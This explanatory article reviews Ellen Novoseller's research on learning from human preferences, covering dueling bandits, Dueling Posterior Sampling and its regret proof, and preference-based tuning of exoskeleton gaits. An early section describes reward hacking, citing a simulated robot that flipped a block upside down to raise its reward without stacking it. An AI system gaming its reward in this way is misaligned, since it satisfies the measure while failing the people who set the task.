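# Ellen Novoseller's research on learning from human preferences

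## Novoseller's career and the problem of learning what people want

Ellen Novoseller is a machine learning and robotics researcher at the US Army's DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory. She studies how a machine can learn what a person wants from small amounts of feedback, such as a choice between two behaviours, a rating, or a moment when the person takes over the controls. She does nearly all of her work with collaborators. One of her papers, in which people wearing a robotic exoskeleton chose between ways of walking, won the best paper award at ICRA 2020, a major robotics conference.

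Her earliest papers, published under her former name, Ellen Feldman, were about force-sensing forceps for eye surgery and about spinal cord stimulation in people with paraplegia. She did her PhD in control and dynamical systems at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), advised by Yisong Yue and Joel Burdick, and defended her thesis in November 2020. She then joined Ken Goldberg's robotics laboratory at UC Berkeley on a fellowship from the Computing Research Association (CRA). CRA's *Announcing the 2020 Computing Innovation Fellows* (2020) describes the fellowship as a bridge for new computing PhDs when the pandemic had disrupted hiring. CRA's *CIFellows 2020 For the Record* lists her start date as January 2021 and her project as robotic manipulation of deformable objects with a human in the loop. Her Berkeley papers include several on cables and garments. She did a second postdoc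 with Nicholas Waytowich at the Army Research Laboratory, then stayed on as a research electrical engineer. As of March 2026, her web page still listed that job and no paper later than 2024. The Army Research Laboratory also lists her as an adviser on a project about how people can work with growing numbers of AI agents.

On her page, Novoseller writes that she is excited about algorithms that could "support people in many personalized ways". Her thesis, *Online Learning from Human Feedback with Applications to Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2021), gives more concrete examples: household chores, surgery and help for people with limited mobility. She wants machines in such settings to adapt to their users quickly, reliably and safely. She has made no known public statement on AI risk or governance, and her known positions are those in her technical papers.

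### Why a reward function is hard to write

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. A programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state of the world. The agent then searches for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that maximizes the total reward. In a board game the reward is easy to choose, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to write a reward function that uses the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how. A simple formula that roughly fits the task will often lead to behaviour that earns a high total reward but isn't what anybody wanted.

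Researchers call this reward hacking. Novoseller takes an example from Popov and colleagues (2017), who wanted a simulated robot to stack blocks. The reward increased with the height of a block's underside, so the robot learned to raise the underside by flipping the block upside down, without picking it up. The robot optimised the reward successfully, but the formula described the task poorly, which is easier to see by watching the robot than by reading the formula.

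A system could instead learn from the judgments of a person watching it. The person could give scores, but Novoseller points to earlier work on how people's scores can drift over time, so a 7 early in a session may not match a 7 an hour later. Demonstrations avoid numbers, but the person has to be able to do the task. Christiano and colleagues mention robots with many joints and bodies quite unlike a human one. A viewer may recognise good movement in such a robot but be unable to produce it.

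A viewer can give a pairwise preference, the answer to "which of these two was better?", without a stable scale or skill at the controls. The direct evidence for this advantage is somewhat weaker than the argument. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people than scores only "in some domains", and Novoseller later co-wrote work that learns from ratings.

Each comparison also yields only a single bit of information, however long the two behaviours ran. The thesis quotes the computer graphics researchers Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, who judged in 2008 that asking a user more than 50 questions would be unacceptable in a real application. Much of the mathematics in Novoseller's work is designed to learn as much as possible from a few dozen bits.

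### From choices to utilities

The standard model assumes that a person attaches a hidden number, the utility u, to each behaviour. The larger the gap between two utilities, the more predictable the choice. A link function turns the gap into a probability, and the usual one is the logistic, or Bradley–Terry, function:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)) / c))

Here c is a "temperature" that sets how noisy the person's answers are. Suppose A's utility exceeds B's by 1. With c = 1, the person picks A about 73% of the time. With c = 10, that falls to about 52%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a learner needs roughly 18 answers to distinguish the first case from a coin toss and roughly 1,500 to distinguish the second.

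The formula uses only the gap between utilities, so adding 100 to every utility changes no prediction. A learner can therefore infer that someone prefers one way of walking to another, but not whether they find either tolerable. The scale is also arbitrary, because doubling c and all the utilities leaves every probability unchanged. Christiano and colleagues deal with this by rescaling their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread.

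Novoseller allows other link functions, as long as the probability never falls as the gap grows and the chances of "A over B" and "B over A" add up to 1. The linear link, which her regret analysis relies on, sets the probability to 1/2 plus the gap divided by c, for gaps of at most c/2 in either direction. A third link assumes that the person privately values each behaviour, with a random Gaussian error in each valuation, and names the behaviour with the higher result.

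When the gap is very large, all three predict that the person almost never errs, but real raters occasionally press the wrong button even on easy questions. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this by assuming a 10% chance of a random answer, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. In her closing chapter, Novoseller leaves open the question of when utilities and standard link functions describe people well, and adds that a user's preferences may change over time.

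### When every trial costs something

Christiano and colleagues applied this model to deep learning. They fitted a neural network reward function to people's choices between clips one to two seconds long and trained a policy on it at the same time. This taught simulated robots and Atari players with between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task. Under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, the approach was later applied to language models. In an MIT talk titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Mitchell calls it the key method behind ChatGPT's capabilities. Lambert's book of the same title describes preference data as a substitute for a formula that nobody can write. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) traces many of the basic techniques to control and robotics, the side of the field on which Novoseller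 works.

An important difference between Novoseller's problem and Christiano's is that a person may have to take part in every trial. His team's agents could practise in simulation between questions, for thousands of hours if necessary, so the main concern was limiting the number of questions. But someone wearing an exoskeleton has to walk every gait the algorithm tries. Novoseller therefore assumes that trials need to be limited as much as questions do. Each bad trial is a loss in itself because a person had to go through it, so an algorithm performs badly if it finds the best behaviour only after a hundred unpleasant ones.

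Regret measures this as the total utility lost during learning compared with always using the best policy. The simplest setting for studying it is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round, the learner picks one option and sees a numerical reward. It has to split its rounds between options it is unsure about and the option that has done best so far.

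In a dueling bandit problem, which Yue and colleagues formalised in 2012, the learner picks two options per round and finds out only which one the person prefers. Each option's regret is the probability that the best option would beat it, minus one half, and the round's regret is the sum of the two. If the learner offers the best option next to one that loses to it 73% of the time, the regret is 0 + 0.23. Once the learner is sure which option is best, it can offer that option against itself with zero regret. This definition measures lost probability instead of lost utility, but Novoseller shows that each quantity bounds the other, up to constants that depend on the slope of the link function. The definition requires an option that beats every other more than half the time. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no such option, but the utility model assumes that preferences are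 never circular in this way.

### Posterior sampling and Gaussian processes

Novoseller's early algorithms choose what to try next by posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling after a 1933 paper by Thompson. The posterior is the set of probabilities the learner assigns to possible models after seeing the data. The learner draws one model at random according to these probabilities and acts as if that model were true.

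For options that either win or lose, this takes two counts per option, W wins and F losses. The learner draws a number for each option from the Beta(W + 1, F + 1) distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and narrows as the counts grow, and then plays the option with the highest draw. If one option has 8 wins and 2 losses and another has 1 of each, the second still gets the higher draw about 18% of the time, so the learner keeps trying it, but less and less often if it keeps losing.

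Keeping a separate count for each option does not work when the options are settings on a dial, because there are infinitely many settings and most will never be tried. A Gaussian process, which is a probability model over smooth functions, lets a learner estimate the utility of untried settings. The smoothness comes from a kernel, a formula for how strongly the utilities of two options are correlated. In the squared exponential kernel that Novoseller uses, the correlation is exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance between the options and l is a "lengthscale" that the designer sets or estimates from data. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one lengthscale and 0.01 at three, so a trial reduces uncertainty about nearby settings but has almost no effect on uncertainty about distant ones.

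The posterior has an exact formula when the data are numerical scores, but not when they are pairwise preferences. Novoseller uses a preference model by Chu and Ghahramani (2005) and approximates its posterior with a Gaussian centred on the most probable utilities.

### Self-Sparring

Her first two algorithms build on one that came out of the same Caltech circle. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms*, a paper that both of her advisers co-wrote, introduced Self-Sparring. Its ancestor is Sparring, by Ailon and colleagues (2014), which pits two ordinary bandit algorithms against each other. Each picks an option, the person compares them, and the algorithm behind the winner gets a reward of 1 while the other gets 0. Self-Sparring keeps a single learner and has it play against itself. In the version for a finite list of options, a round goes like this:

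1. For every option, draw a number from Beta(W + 1, F + 1), and select the option with the highest draw.
2. Repeat with fresh draws until there are m options on the table (two, for an ordinary duel).
3. Show them to the person and record whichever comparisons the person makes.
4. For each comparison, add to the winner's W and the loser's F, in steps whose size a learning rate sets.

The algorithm explores less as the posterior narrows, without a separate rule for when to stop. Early on, the draws vary widely, so the two picks usually differ. Later, both picks land on the same option more and more often, until the algorithm is comparing the best option with itself and regret is zero.

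Proving that this works takes some care because the usual analysis of Thompson sampling assumes that each option's payoff distribution stays fixed. Here, an option's wins depend on its opponents, which improve as the learner improves, so a 60% record from the early rounds may be worth less than a 50% record from the late ones. Sui and colleagues first show that the algorithm never abandons any option for good, then that its picks concentrate on the best one. From that point, each pick faces a nearly fixed opponent, and the problem resembles an ordinary bandit problem. Regret then grows in proportion to K ln(T)/Δ, where K is the number of options, T the number of rounds and Δ the gap between the best two options. Thompson sampling has the same rate when it receives numerical rewards. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles ln(T).

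The theorem requires a strict order among the options and a condition called approximate linearity. If A beats B, then A's margin over any weaker option C must exceed B's margin over C by at least a fixed fraction of A's margin over B. The condition is fairly mild, since the logistic link function satisfies it as long as utilities are bounded. A bigger limitation for Novoseller's purposes is that the guarantee only describes the long run, while a person in a clinic may have the patience for only thirty trials. Sui and colleagues offer simulations for shorter runs.

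A second version of Self-Sparring replaces the counts with a Gaussian process, so one comparison also changes the estimates for similar options. This version is closest to Novoseller's exoskeleton studies.

In both versions, the learner picks options and the person judges them directly. Learning preferences is harder when a robot acts over time. The robot follows a policy, chance affects what happens next, and the person sees a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions in one run. Their answer is still one bit, and it doesn't show which steps influenced it. Novoseller's Dueling Posterior Sampling applies Self-Sparring's two independent draws to this setting.

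## 2019 to 2020: Dueling Posterior Sampling and its regret guarantee

By 2019, preference-based reinforcement learning had worked on Atari games, simulated robots and models of how people like a car to drive. Researchers had also proved several limits on how much dueling bandit algorithms lose while learning. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) proved what they believe is the first such limit for agents that learn from preferences and act over time.

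The bandit proofs do not apply directly, because a good policy can have an unlucky run and lose the comparison. The learner also does not initially know how the environment responds to its actions.

### How the algorithm works

Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS) keeps two posteriors. One covers the environment's dynamics, meaning the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. The other covers the reward function. A round goes like this:

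1. Draw one set of dynamics and one set of rewards from the posteriors.
2. Compute the policy that would be best if both draws were true.
3. Repeat with fresh draws to get a second policy.
4. Run both policies in the real environment and ask the person which trajectory was better.
5. Update both posteriors.

The second step uses value iteration, a standard method that works backward from the end of the run. At the last time step, the best action is the one with the highest reward. This gives the value of each state at that point, which the learner uses to find the best action one time step earlier, and so on back to the start.

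The learner sees every transition, so it can learn the dynamics fairly easily by counting how often each action led to each next state. Learning the rewards is much harder because the learner has to work out which states and actions were responsible for the person's answer, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. Each trajectory lasts 50 steps in two of the paper's three test problems.

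### Credit assignment by linear regression

DPS describes each trajectory by a vector of visit counts, with one entry for every combination of state and action. If a trajectory's utility is the sum of the rewards along the way, it equals the visit counts multiplied by the rewards. Let x be the second trajectory's counts minus the first's, and let y be +1/2 if the person prefers the second and −1/2 if not. Under the linear link, with the constant c folded into the rewards, the average value of y is exactly the utility gap. The learner can then estimate the rewards by linear regression:

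M = λI + Σxxᵀ

estimate = M⁻¹Σyx

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that keeps the estimates near zero when there is little data. DPS samples rewards from a Gaussian centred on the estimate, with covariance proportional to M⁻¹.

Take an environment with one state, two actions and runs of two steps. The first trajectory uses action 1 twice, so its counts are (2, 0). The second uses action 2 twice, which gives (0, 2), and the person prefers it. With λ = 1:

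x = (−2, 2) and y = +1/2

M = [[5, −4], [−4, 5]]

estimate = (−1/9, 1/9)

The estimated utility gap between the trajectories is 4/9, so the model predicts that the person would choose the second one again with probability 1/2 + 4/9, or about 94%. This is a strong prediction from one answer, and the estimate is still uncertain. According to M⁻¹, the variance of the difference between the two rewards has fallen from 2 to 2/9. The variance of their sum is still 2, because comparisons carry no information about the rewards' common level. This level doesn't affect the choice of policy as long as all runs have the same length.

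M depends on which trajectories the person compared, but not on the answers. If the person gives the opposite answer next time, the estimate returns to (0, 0), but the variance of the difference falls again, to 2/17, so the model assigns more probability to the two actions being about equally good.

The theorem covers a version of DPS whose covariance also includes a factor β², which grows slowly with the amount of data. This factor comes from an earlier bound on regression error and makes the learner explore too much. Suppose the two constants in β (a noise bound and a limit on the size of the rewards) are both 1 and the allowed failure probability is 5%. After the comparison above, a fresh draw would still favour action 1 about 45% of the time, compared with 32% without β². Novoseller and colleagues left β² out of their experiments because of this excess exploration, so the algorithm they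 tested differs slightly from the one in their theorem.

### The proof

The theorem gives an asymptotic regret rate of S√(2AT log A), with probability 1 − δ for a chosen failure probability δ. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and T is the number of steps each of the two policies has taken. The regret is Bayesian, meaning it is averaged over the environments and rewards that the prior allows. Because the rate grows with the square root of T, four times as many steps double the regret, and the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

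The proof first shows that DPS is consistent, meaning that its probability of choosing the best policy approaches 1. Suppose the learner stopped trying some action in a state it keeps visiting. It would get no new data about that action, so the posterior for its reward would stay wide. The learner would eventually draw a reward high enough to make the action worth trying, which contradicts the assumption. The learner therefore never stops trying any action it can reach, and its model of the dynamics converges.

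A similar argument applies to the rewards. While the learner is unsure about some combination of rewards, its two independent draws have at least a fixed chance of pointing in opposite directions on it. The resulting policies tend to produce trajectories that differ in that combination, so the person's answer reduces the uncertainty.

Next, the proof bounds the regret of one policy while its opponent comes from a fixed distribution. It uses the information ratio, which Russo and Van Roy introduced for ordinary bandits in 2016:

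Γ = (expected regret in this round)² / (information gained in this round about which policy is best)

If Γ stays below some limit, a round can only have a large expected loss if it also yields a lot of information. There is a finite amount to learn, so such rounds must become rarer. Novoseller and colleagues show that the limit is SA/2 once the dynamics model has converged. For RiverSwim, one of their test problems, with 6 states and 2 actions, the limit is 6. A round with an expected loss of 0.3 must then yield at least 0.3²/6 = 0.015 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

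RiverSwim has 2³⁰⁰ possible policies, with two choices for each state at each of 50 steps. Identifying the best policy takes at most log(2³⁰⁰), or about 208 nats, of information. The regret of one policy after N rounds is then at most √(6 × 208 × N), where 6 is the upper limit on Γ. This limit can be so low because all the policies affect utility through the same 12 expected visit counts.

In DPS the opponent's distribution changes because the opponent improves too. But consistency means that the distribution converges, and the last part of the proof shows that the limit on Γ still holds as it does. The same bound therefore applies to both policies, and adding their regrets gives the final rate.

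The usual proofs for linear bandits, where an option's reward is a weighted sum of its features, would not have worked here. They measure the learner's uncertainty about each option it chooses, xᵀM⁻¹x, and show that the total over all rounds grows slowly, because choosing an option reduces the uncertainty about it. With preferences, the learner incurs regret for both trajectories but learns only from the difference between them. In the two-action example, a learner that has settled on action 2 compares (0, 2) with itself. The difference is zero, so M stops changing and the total grows by 40/9 every round, even though the regret is zero.

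The proof looks weakest in its bound on Γ, which assumes that DPS picks each policy with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the data. This is true of draws from an exact posterior, but the theorem's draws come from a Gaussian approximation deliberately widened by β², and the proof does not address the difference. The regret rate depends on this assumption, though the consistency result does not.

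### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem requires utility to be a sum of rewards for individual steps, so two runs with the same visit counts must have the same utility, even if the order of visits differs. Someone who judges a walk by its worst stumble, or by how it ended, does not fit this model. A designer could add some history to the state, such as whether the walker has already stumbled, but this increases the number of states, S, and the bound grows in proportion to S.

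The linear link is a stronger assumption than it may seem. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while another always earns 0.01. The first policy earns ten times as much on average, but a person who always picks the trajectory with the higher reward will choose the second policy's trajectory 90% of the time.

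The linear link avoids this problem because the rare big win produces a much clearer preference than the frequent tiny loss, so the answers average out correctly. With error-free answers, a linear regression on comparisons between these two policies would place the three outcomes at equal distances and choose the policy with the certain 0.01. Xu and colleagues also prove that error-free answers can make three policies beat one another in a cycle. The more realistic logistic link is close to linear when utility gaps are small and close to error-free when they are large, so the theorem's assumption is safest when the trajectories are fairly similar.

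DPS also needs a finite set of states. For RiverSwim, it must estimate 12 rewards and 72 transition probabilities. In Mountain Car, another test problem, the state consists of a position and a velocity. The paper divides each into 10 intervals, which gives 300 rewards and 30,000 transition probabilities. A robot arm with six joints, with each joint's angle also divided into 10 intervals, would have a million states.

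Finally, the guarantee describes how regret grows eventually, but not when that rate starts to apply. Novoseller and colleagues note that the bound against a fixed opponent would hold from the first round if the dynamics were known, and they expect the learner to learn the dynamics much faster than the rewards. But even if the final formula held from the start, it would be too loose to be useful with a person willing to answer 50 questions. The linear link caps the utility gap between two trajectories at 1/2, so total regret over N rounds is at most N. For RiverSwim, the formula gives about 71√N, which drops below N only after about 5,000 comparisons.

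### Experiments with simulated preferences

The experiments are a better guide to how DPS performs in practice, although no people took part. A program compared the true total rewards of two trajectories, which the learner could not see, and gave a noisy answer. Novoseller and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times in each of three environments:

- In RiverSwim, the agent quickly finds a small reward by always choosing one action. A much larger reward lies at the other end of the river, and the agent has to keep choosing the other action to reach it.
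- The random MDPs (Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical form of such problems) have 10 states and 5 actions, with randomly generated dynamics and rewards.
- In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. It loses one point per step, for up to 500 steps.

Most of the simulated answers followed the logistic link. Its temperature c ranged from 0.001, which is almost error-free, to 10, or to 100 in Mountain Car, where total rewards vary more. Novoseller and her coauthors also tested the linear link, with c so high that an answer was certain only if the gap in total reward was the largest conceivable. With a gap a tenth of that size, the answer favors the higher total reward 55% of the time.

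DPS clearly outperformed the baseline, Every-Visit Preference Monte Carlo (EPMC), a 2013 algorithm by Wirth and Fürnkranz that explores by taking some actions at random. Novoseller and her colleagues tuned EPMC separately for each noise level but tuned DPS only on the least noisy answers, so the tuning probably did not favour DPS.

They used posterior sampling reinforcement learning (PSRL), which works like DPS but sees the true reward at every step, as an upper bound. DPS was competitive with it, which is the more impressive result because over two 50-step runs PSRL receives 100 rewards, while DPS receives one bit indicating which run was preferred.

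The results depended little on the method of credit assignment. Besides linear regression, Novoseller and her coauthors tried a Gaussian process version of the preference model and a cruder Gaussian process regression, which scores the winning trajectory +1/2 and the losing one −1/2 and treats these scores as the trajectories' total utilities. The Gaussian process methods often performed best, although the regret theorem does not cover them.

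In RiverSwim, most versions of DPS learned faster with noisy answers (c = 1) than with almost error-free ones. Novoseller and colleagues explain that accurate answers make it harder to escape the small reward. Early in learning, a run that collects the small reward beats one that heads for the large reward and doesn't reach it. Accurate answers count against every such attempt, while an occasional mistake probably keeps the learner trying for the large reward.

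The experiments went beyond the theorem by using answers drawn from a logistic model and, in Mountain Car, runs of varying length. But they did not test the assumption that a person's utility is a sum of rewards, because the simulated person's utility always was.

### Later theory

Xu and colleagues describe DPS as, as far as they know, the only earlier method with a provable guarantee. They object that its estimates could take time exponential in the length of a run to converge, and that the computation is too slow for more than a few states.

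Their own algorithm, Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS), works backwards from the last step of the run without estimating the person's rewards. At each state, a dueling bandit algorithm finds the best action, given the policy already chosen for the later steps. To reach a state often enough to test actions there, PEPS trains on an artificial reward of 1 for getting to it.

PEPS finds a policy within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ, given a suitable bandit algorithm and an assumption about preferences that includes the linear link as a special case. It needs on the order of H²SA log(S/δ)/ε² comparisons, where H is the number of steps in a run. This is a finite-time guarantee, but it is still far from practical. For a 4 × 4 grid with two actions, six steps and ε = 0.1, the formula gives more than 100,000 comparisons before multiplying by the logarithm and any constants.

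In simulations, PEPS did much better than this. Xu and colleagues allowed between two and eight runs per state on such a grid and on random MDPs, and PEPS beat both DPS and EPMC. However, they judged each algorithm by its final policy, and they acknowledge that DPS has a different goal, to keep losses low while learning. PEPS will steer towards a bad state to test actions there, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not for someone strapped into the robot. Xu and colleagues left finite-time regret bounds to future work.

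*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses optimism instead of random draws. Its algorithm looks for a model that fits the person's answers and predicts a high return relative to a fixed reference policy, then tries the policy that this model recommends. It switches to the reference policy partway through a run and collects a comparison for each possible switching point, which should make it easier to tell which steps deserve credit. The algorithm works with a general class of functions, so it does not need a separate reward for every state and action.

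*Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) returns to posterior sampling over both rewards and dynamics. The work is motivated by the post-training of generative AI models on users' preferences in multi-turn conversations. The learner starts with existing preferences from a rater of unknown competence, then collects new data purely to explore. The algorithm is inspired by top-two Thompson sampling, a bandit method that redraws until it has two different candidates. DPS has no such rule, so its two policies increasingly coincide and it learns less from each comparison.

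Agnihotri and colleagues prove what they call the first Bayesian guarantees on simple regret for preference-based reinforcement learning. Simple regret is how far the policy chosen at the end falls short of the best one, and it excludes losses during learning. Novoseller's theorem is about those losses, so both claims to be first are compatible. An approximate version of Agnihotri and colleagues' algorithm outperformed existing baselines in simulations and in image generation, where a bad trial does the user little harm.

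## 2019 to 2021: Fitting an exoskeleton's walk to its user

Novoseller's exoskeleton studies used Atalante, a lower-body exoskeleton that the company Wandercraft developed for people with paralysed legs. It has 12 motorized joints, balances without crutches and does the walking for its wearer.

An optimisation program works out each gait, or way of walking, in advance. It looks for joint movements that minimise a quantity such as the energy needed to cover a given distance, while keeping the walk stable from step to step. This is slow, so engineers compute a library of gaits that differ in settings such as step length. An operator can then switch between gaits immediately, but has to decide which one suits the wearer.

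Other researchers had tuned exoskeletons by measuring how much energy the wearer burned. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, also measured this but found that it didn't indicate preferences, because walking in Atalante doesn't require any effort from the wearer. They knew of no other way to measure comfort, so they asked the wearers for their preferences.

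### CoSpar

Their algorithm, CoSpar, to which Tucker and Novoseller contributed equally, extends the Gaussian process version of Self-Sparring. A trial goes like this:

1. Draw one utility function at random from the posterior and select the gait with the highest utility.
2. Let the wearer walk with it for as long as they need, then ask whether it was better or worse than the previous gait. "No preference" is an acceptable answer.
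3. Ask whether the wearer would like to change anything, such as taking longer steps.
4. Update the posterior with both answers.

Self-Sparring uses two new gaits for each comparison, so 20 walks would give 10 comparisons. With CoSpar, the wearer compares each gait with the one before it, so 20 walks give 19. CoSpar also allows comparisons with earlier gaits, but the wearers had difficulty remembering more than two at a time.

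The third step collects coactive feedback, a person's suggestion for improving the behaviour just tried. In the step-length trials, "slightly longer" meant an increase of 10% of the available range, or 1 cm. If the wearer says this after walking with 12 cm steps, CoSpar records a preference for 13 cm over 12 cm. The wearer hasn't tried 13 cm steps, so the designer can give suggestions less weight than comparisons. In simulations with 100 random utility functions, adding suggestions improved the results in every configuration.

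Three able-bodied people each tested CoSpar for 20 trials on 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. The Gaussian process had a lengthscale of 3 cm, which makes utilities almost perfectly correlated (0.97) between neighbouring step lengths and almost independent between opposite ends of the range. One answer therefore gave information about several step lengths, and after five trials CoSpar had narrowed its search to a fairly small region.

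After the 20 trials, each person walked with the gaits that the model rated highest, average and lowest, in random order, and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three people's rankings matched the model's. Random rankings would all match once in 216 attempts. One of the three people then repeated the procedure with two pairs of settings, step length with step duration and step length with step width, and the rankings again matched the model's. These results show that CoSpar could distinguish good gaits from bad ones, but not that the gait it rated highest was the best available.

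### LineCoSpar

CoSpar updates its estimates for every gait in the library after each trial. Six settings with 10 values each give 1,000,000 gaits, and the table of covariances between their utilities would have a trillion entries, or about 8 terabytes at standard precision. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020), Tucker, Cheng and colleagues found CoSpar inconveniently slow with four settings and unusable with five or more.

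Their alternative, LineCoSpar, searches along one line at a time. It draws a line in a random direction through the gait with the highest estimated utility and places, say, 10 gaits along the line. It then computes the posterior only for these gaits and the ones it already has feedback on, and chooses among them by posterior sampling.

Each trial adds at most two gaits to the list, the one the person tried and the one they suggested. At trial t, the model therefore covers at most 10 + 2(t − 1) gaits. By trial 30, that is at most 68 gaits and a covariance table of 4,624 entries. This limit doesn't depend on the number of settings, so it would be the same with 12 settings as with six.

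The algorithm never considers most of the million gaits, so it relies on the lines passing through good ones. A line can change several settings together, so Tucker and colleagues expect this to work well when preferences for those settings are linked, for example if people who like short steps also like quick ones.

In simulations with three settings, LineCoSpar improved faster than CoSpar. But it also used a logistic link function instead of a Gaussian one, and the comparison doesn't show how much that change contributed. To estimate how many trials a person would need, Tucker and colleagues ran LineCoSpar on 100 random functions of six settings. It reached high values in about 20 trials with the help of suggestions.

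These functions were probably easier than a person's preferences. As printed, their formula simplifies to a weighted sum of the settings, so increasing a setting is always good or always bad, and the best gait has every setting at its minimum or maximum. Such a formula can't represent someone who likes medium-length steps.

Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton then tested LineCoSpar on step length, duration, width and height, and on pelvic roll and pitch. Each completed 30 trials in about an hour. The researchers then had each person compare the predicted best gait with four random ones, without announcing this step.

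The predicted gait won 20 of the 24 comparisons. If the predicted gaits had also been picked at random, the chance of this many wins would have been only about 1%, so the algorithm learned something about what these people liked. But for subject 4, the prediction won only one of four comparisons. If the answers were error-free, a gait better than 80% of the others would do this badly only 3% of the time, so the algorithm probably failed for this person.

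Random gaits are easy to beat, so even four wins are weak evidence that a predicted gait is close to the best one. A gait better than 80% of the others would win all four comparisons 41% of the time, yet as many as 200,000 of the million gaits could be better than it. The comparisons also don't show that personal tuning was necessary, because a single gait that everyone found fairly comfortable could have beaten random ones too. A more direct test would have let each volunteer try the others' predicted best gaits.

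### Do people prefer stable gaits?

Tucker and colleagues also looked for a measurement that could explain the preferences. If they found one, engineers could build it into the program that generates the gaits.

They compared two measures related to stability. A walk is statically stable if the body's centre of mass stays above the area of support formed by the feet, and dynamically stable if the body tips beyond this area and the next step prevents a fall. All of Atalante's gaits are dynamically stable, but some are closer to static than others. The static measure scores gaits higher when the centre of mass stays close to the point where the feet press on the ground. The dynamic measure is based on the distance between the swinging foot and the place where it will land.

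Tucker and colleagues also tested a formula with four terms, including the dynamic measure. They fitted its weights to five people's preferences and used it to predict the sixth person's. The table gives the percentage of preferences each measure predicted correctly, along with the results of the LineCoSpar trials.

| Subject | Predicted best step length | Wins against random gaits | Four-term formula | Dynamic measure | Static measure |
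|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 cm | 3 of 4 | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 13.6 cm | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 3 | 13.7 cm | 4 of 4 | 62.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 12.7 cm | 1 of 4 | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 16.1 cm | 4 of 4 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 6 | 17.7 cm | 4 of 4 | 87.5% | 37.5% | 75% |

The paper says that the four-term formula and the dynamic measure both capture the preferences of five of the six subjects, all but subject 5. Its figures support this for the formula, but the dynamic measure does better than chance for only three subjects. The static measure also does better than chance for three, and its average is slightly higher (64.6% against 62.5%). Tucker's 2023 Caltech doctoral thesis, *Enabling Robust and User-Customized Bipedal Locomotion on Lower-Body Assistive Devices*, repeats both the claim and the figures.

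The study therefore gives little reason to think that most people prefer more dynamic gaits, but it gives some evidence that one objective won't suit everyone. The static measure correctly predicted all of subject 5's preferences and the dynamic measure almost none, so subject 5 would probably have disliked a gait designed to do well on the dynamic measure. The subjects' predicted best step lengths also cover almost the whole available range. But each percentage depends on only a few comparisons, and some of the differences between predictions may be errors that more trials would have corrected.

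### ROIAL: mapping preferences

CoSpar and LineCoSpar concentrate on gaits that seem promising, so they learn little about the rest. This focus is useful for someone who wants a comfortable walk soon, but less useful for a researcher who wants to know why people prefer some gaits to others. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), including Novoseller, aimed to estimate utility across all the acceptable gaits rather than find the best one. They accepted that their estimates would be less detailed near the best gait.

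An algorithm that explores this widely could keep giving the wearer gaits that feel unsafe. Comparisons don't show whether a gait is tolerable, so in ROIAL the wearer also labels each gait "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good". "Very bad" means the gait felt unsafe, or so uncomfortable that the wearer never wants to repeat it.

Choosing one of four labels can give up to two bits of information, compared with one bit for a comparison. But Li and colleagues expected labels to be noisier, because a person has to remember all the earlier gaits to label consistently. Comparisons can also distinguish between two gaits with the same label, so ROIAL uses both labels and comparisons.

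It considers a gait only if

estimated utility + λ × uncertainty > threshold for "very bad"

where the uncertainty is the posterior's standard deviation. A positive λ gives unfamiliar gaits the benefit of the doubt, and a negative one avoids them. Many safe-exploration methods are strictly cautious because they treat a single unsafe action as a catastrophe. Li and colleagues considered an occasional bad walk tolerable. In their simulations, λ = −0.45 reduced the number of very bad trials without making the predictions for acceptable gaits noticeably worse. But the paper gives λ as +0.45 for the human trials, which is a less cautious setting.

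From the gaits that pass this test, ROIAL chooses the one whose label and comparison it expects to be most informative:

information = uncertainty about the answers − uncertainty that would remain if the utilities were known

The model may give two gaits an equal chance of winning a comparison. If its estimates show with little uncertainty that the gaits are about equally good, the person will also find it hard to choose, and the answer will be close to a coin toss. Both terms are then about one bit, so the model learns almost nothing. If its estimates show that one gait is much better but not which one, the person can answer easily. The second term is then close to zero, and the answer provides almost a full bit.

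Three able-bodied people tested ROIAL on a set of 1,750 gaits, which differed in step length, step duration, pelvis roll and pelvis pitch. Each person did 30 trials, covering less than 2% of the gaits, and then 10 more to check the predictions. Most predicted labels were within one category of the one the person gave. This standard is lenient because there are only four categories, so if the model predicts "neutral", three of the four labels count as close enough.

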